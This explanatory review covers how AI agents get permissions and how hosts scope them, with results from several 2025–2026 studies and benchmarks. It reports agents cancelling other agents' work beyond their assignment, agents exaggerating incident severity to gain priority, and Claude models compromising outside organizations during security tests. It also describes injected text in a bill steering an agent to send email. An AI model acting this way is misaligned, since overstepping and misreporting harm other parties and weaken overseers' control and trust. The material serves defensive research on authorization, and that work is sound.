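1. A model, GLM-5.2, read a skill and invented a task, the necessary files, and a step-by-step procedure listing the tools and files for each step.
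2. A teacher agent carried out the task with the procedure in view, and set permissions whenever it delegated a step. The host enforced them, so a poor choice could make the step fail.
3. A judge model checked the results, the permissions and the use of the skill, without seeing the procedure. It kept 2,871 of 4,413 examples.
4. The researchers removed the procedures and trained smaller models on the remaining examples, so those models had to work out the permissions from the task.

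They tested the trained models on ClawArena-Team:

| Model | Tool precision | File precision | Rounds completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, before | 59.9% | 35.4% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, after | 73.3% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, before | 48.1% | 21.7% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, after | 57.3% | 43.9% | 45.0% |

In one scenario, a sub-agent had to compare two satellite images. Before training, the larger model gave it the whole image folder and three tools. After training, the model granted only the two images, one file describing them, and the reading tool.

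The trained 35B model granted file access more precisely than any of the 12 managers tested by Xiong and colleagues, including GLM-5.2, the teacher model that produced its training examples. The procedures seem to explain much of this, because the model reached only 38.3% file precision when trained on examples the teacher produced without them. Training on an existing dataset about teamwork between agents, which doesn't teach permissions, raised completion slightly to 48.1% but lowered file precision to 22.4%, so learning to delegate evidently doesn't teach a model to grant less.

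These are small open models, and larger models may gain less. The trained 35B model still completed fewer rounds than most of the 12 managers, and sub-agents still left about 40% of their files unopened on average. The method also treats a skill's instructions as a guide to what a task needs, so if a skill unnecessarily sends every report to an outsider, the procedure may include that step and the model could learn to permit it.

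### Permissions that are too broad for one assignment

Permissions that fit a role can still be much too broad for a particular assignment. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) studied agents whose instructions assigned them certain resources but whose platform also let them change other agents' resources. Nobody hijacked the agents or told them to interfere.

In one simulation, two agents each prepared a software release on shared machines. Either agent could cancel the other's work, though its assignment covered only its own release. Kanchi varied three conditions: whether the agents competed for reward, whether the prompt listed the action against the other agent, and whether it explained the benefit. Each combination ran 52 times. The table gives the number of runs in which an agent interfered:

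| Conditions | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action not listed, in all four combinations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Listed, with competition | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Listed, with the benefit explained | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Listed, with both | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The permission was the same throughout, and the tool was always available. A host may therefore reduce interference by not listing other agents' resources, but this isn't guaranteed to prevent it. The reward was also unusual, since most companies don't reward one agent when another fails.

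Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 runs. Their stated reason was usually that interfering would harm the other agent, rather than that it went beyond their assignment. They might therefore behave differently when an action seems harmless.

The same gap has caused damage outside simulations. Kanchi cites Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure that Claude models had compromised three outside organizations during security tests. The models had wrongly treated every system they could reach as part of the test.

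Kanchi argues that organizations can't realistically rewrite permissions for every assignment. But in a second simulation, a program that checked each action against the assignment record blocked all interference, and so did a model acting as a judge. If an organization keeps such a record in a form software can read, a host can use it to limit what an agent may do without rewriting anyone's role.

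The agents in that second simulation handled security incidents. With either check, avoidable missed deadlines fell from 14 or 15 in 40 runs to at most one. Both checks still allowed an agent to exaggerate the severity of its own incident to get ahead of the other agent, because the incident was within that agent's assignment.

### Calculating the smallest grant

MiniScope replaces the model's judgment about permissions with a calculation. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, built it for agents connected to services such as Gmail and Slack. It works between the agent and the service:

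1. The agent submits a plan listing the tool calls it wants to make.
2. MiniScope looks up which permissions cover each call and calculates the least sensitive set that covers them all. It treats a permission that allows more tools as more sensitive.
3. It asks the user to approve any permission they haven't already granted.
4. It checks every call against the approved permissions and keeps the user's credentials away from the agent.

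When Zhu and colleagues had language models choose the permissions instead of MiniScope, commercial models found the best answer 70% to 83% of the time and open models 20% to 34%. MiniScope's calculation added only 1% to 7% to the running time. The requests were synthetic but used the permissions of ten real applications.

MiniScope finds the smallest grant for the agent's plan, which may not match the user's request. If malicious text in a bill leads the agent to add an email to its plan, MiniScope will correctly calculate the permission needed to send it, and only the user can then stop the email. Once the user has approved sending mail, MiniScope doesn't stop the agent from sending more. MiniScope covers only single agents. When a task has several smallest grants, none of which contains another, its choice depends on how it scores sensitivity.

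### Who should set each grant

The evidence favors dividing the decision, because the model, the skill's author, the user and the host know different things.

A model can use its plan to choose permissions for a task, but it both grants unneeded permissions and omits needed ones. Training can help, and so can having the model choose before it reads anything hostile. In CapScope, a system for coding agents described in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), the model predicts what a task will need before it reads any project files or tool results. The host checks the prediction and uses it to set a permission limit for the whole task, including sub-agents. A malicious file can't influence the prediction, but the model has to make it without having seen the project.

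A skill's author knows the procedure but not the user's request. The training results suggest that authors' instructions contain useful information about which permissions each step needs. But Wu and colleagues found over-privileged skills, which is a reason not to let authors approve their own lists.

The user knows the purpose of the task but is poorly placed to review a stream of permission requests. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that users accepted about 93% of permission prompts. Many of those requests may have been reasonable, but a user who nearly always agrees may not notice an unreasonable one. MiniScope asks fewer questions, but in a simulation of three months of Gmail use it still asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the type of user.

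Deriving permissions from the request itself makes better use of the user's knowledge. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues point out in *PAuth* that OAuth typically grants permission to make transfers in general, even if the user asked only to send $100 to Bob. Their system treats the request as permission for that one transfer. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that any other call prompts a question to the user. The same happens with requests such as "read this file and follow the instructions", because the user hasn't said what the instructions are. The office agent would therefore still have to ask when told to "deal with this week's bills".

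The host can enforce limits, but it can't determine what a task needs unless someone supplies that information. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents respect authorization, supports having the host enforce any denial that a program can check, and training the model to fail less often on authorized requests. If the host relies on a second model instead, it is exposed to that model's mistakes. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning*, the reviewer in Claude Code's automatic mode missed 17% of 52 actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

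In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes dividing the decision between the company and a classifier. The company limits which tools each role can use and forbids certain combinations of tools, and the classifier selects what the current task needs within those limits. A mistake by the classifier could give the agent an unneeded tool or withhold one the task requires, but it could never give the agent a tool outside the role's limits. Surapani and colleagues say that tests of such systems should measure wrongful denials and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented, but researchers haven't yet agreed on common measures.
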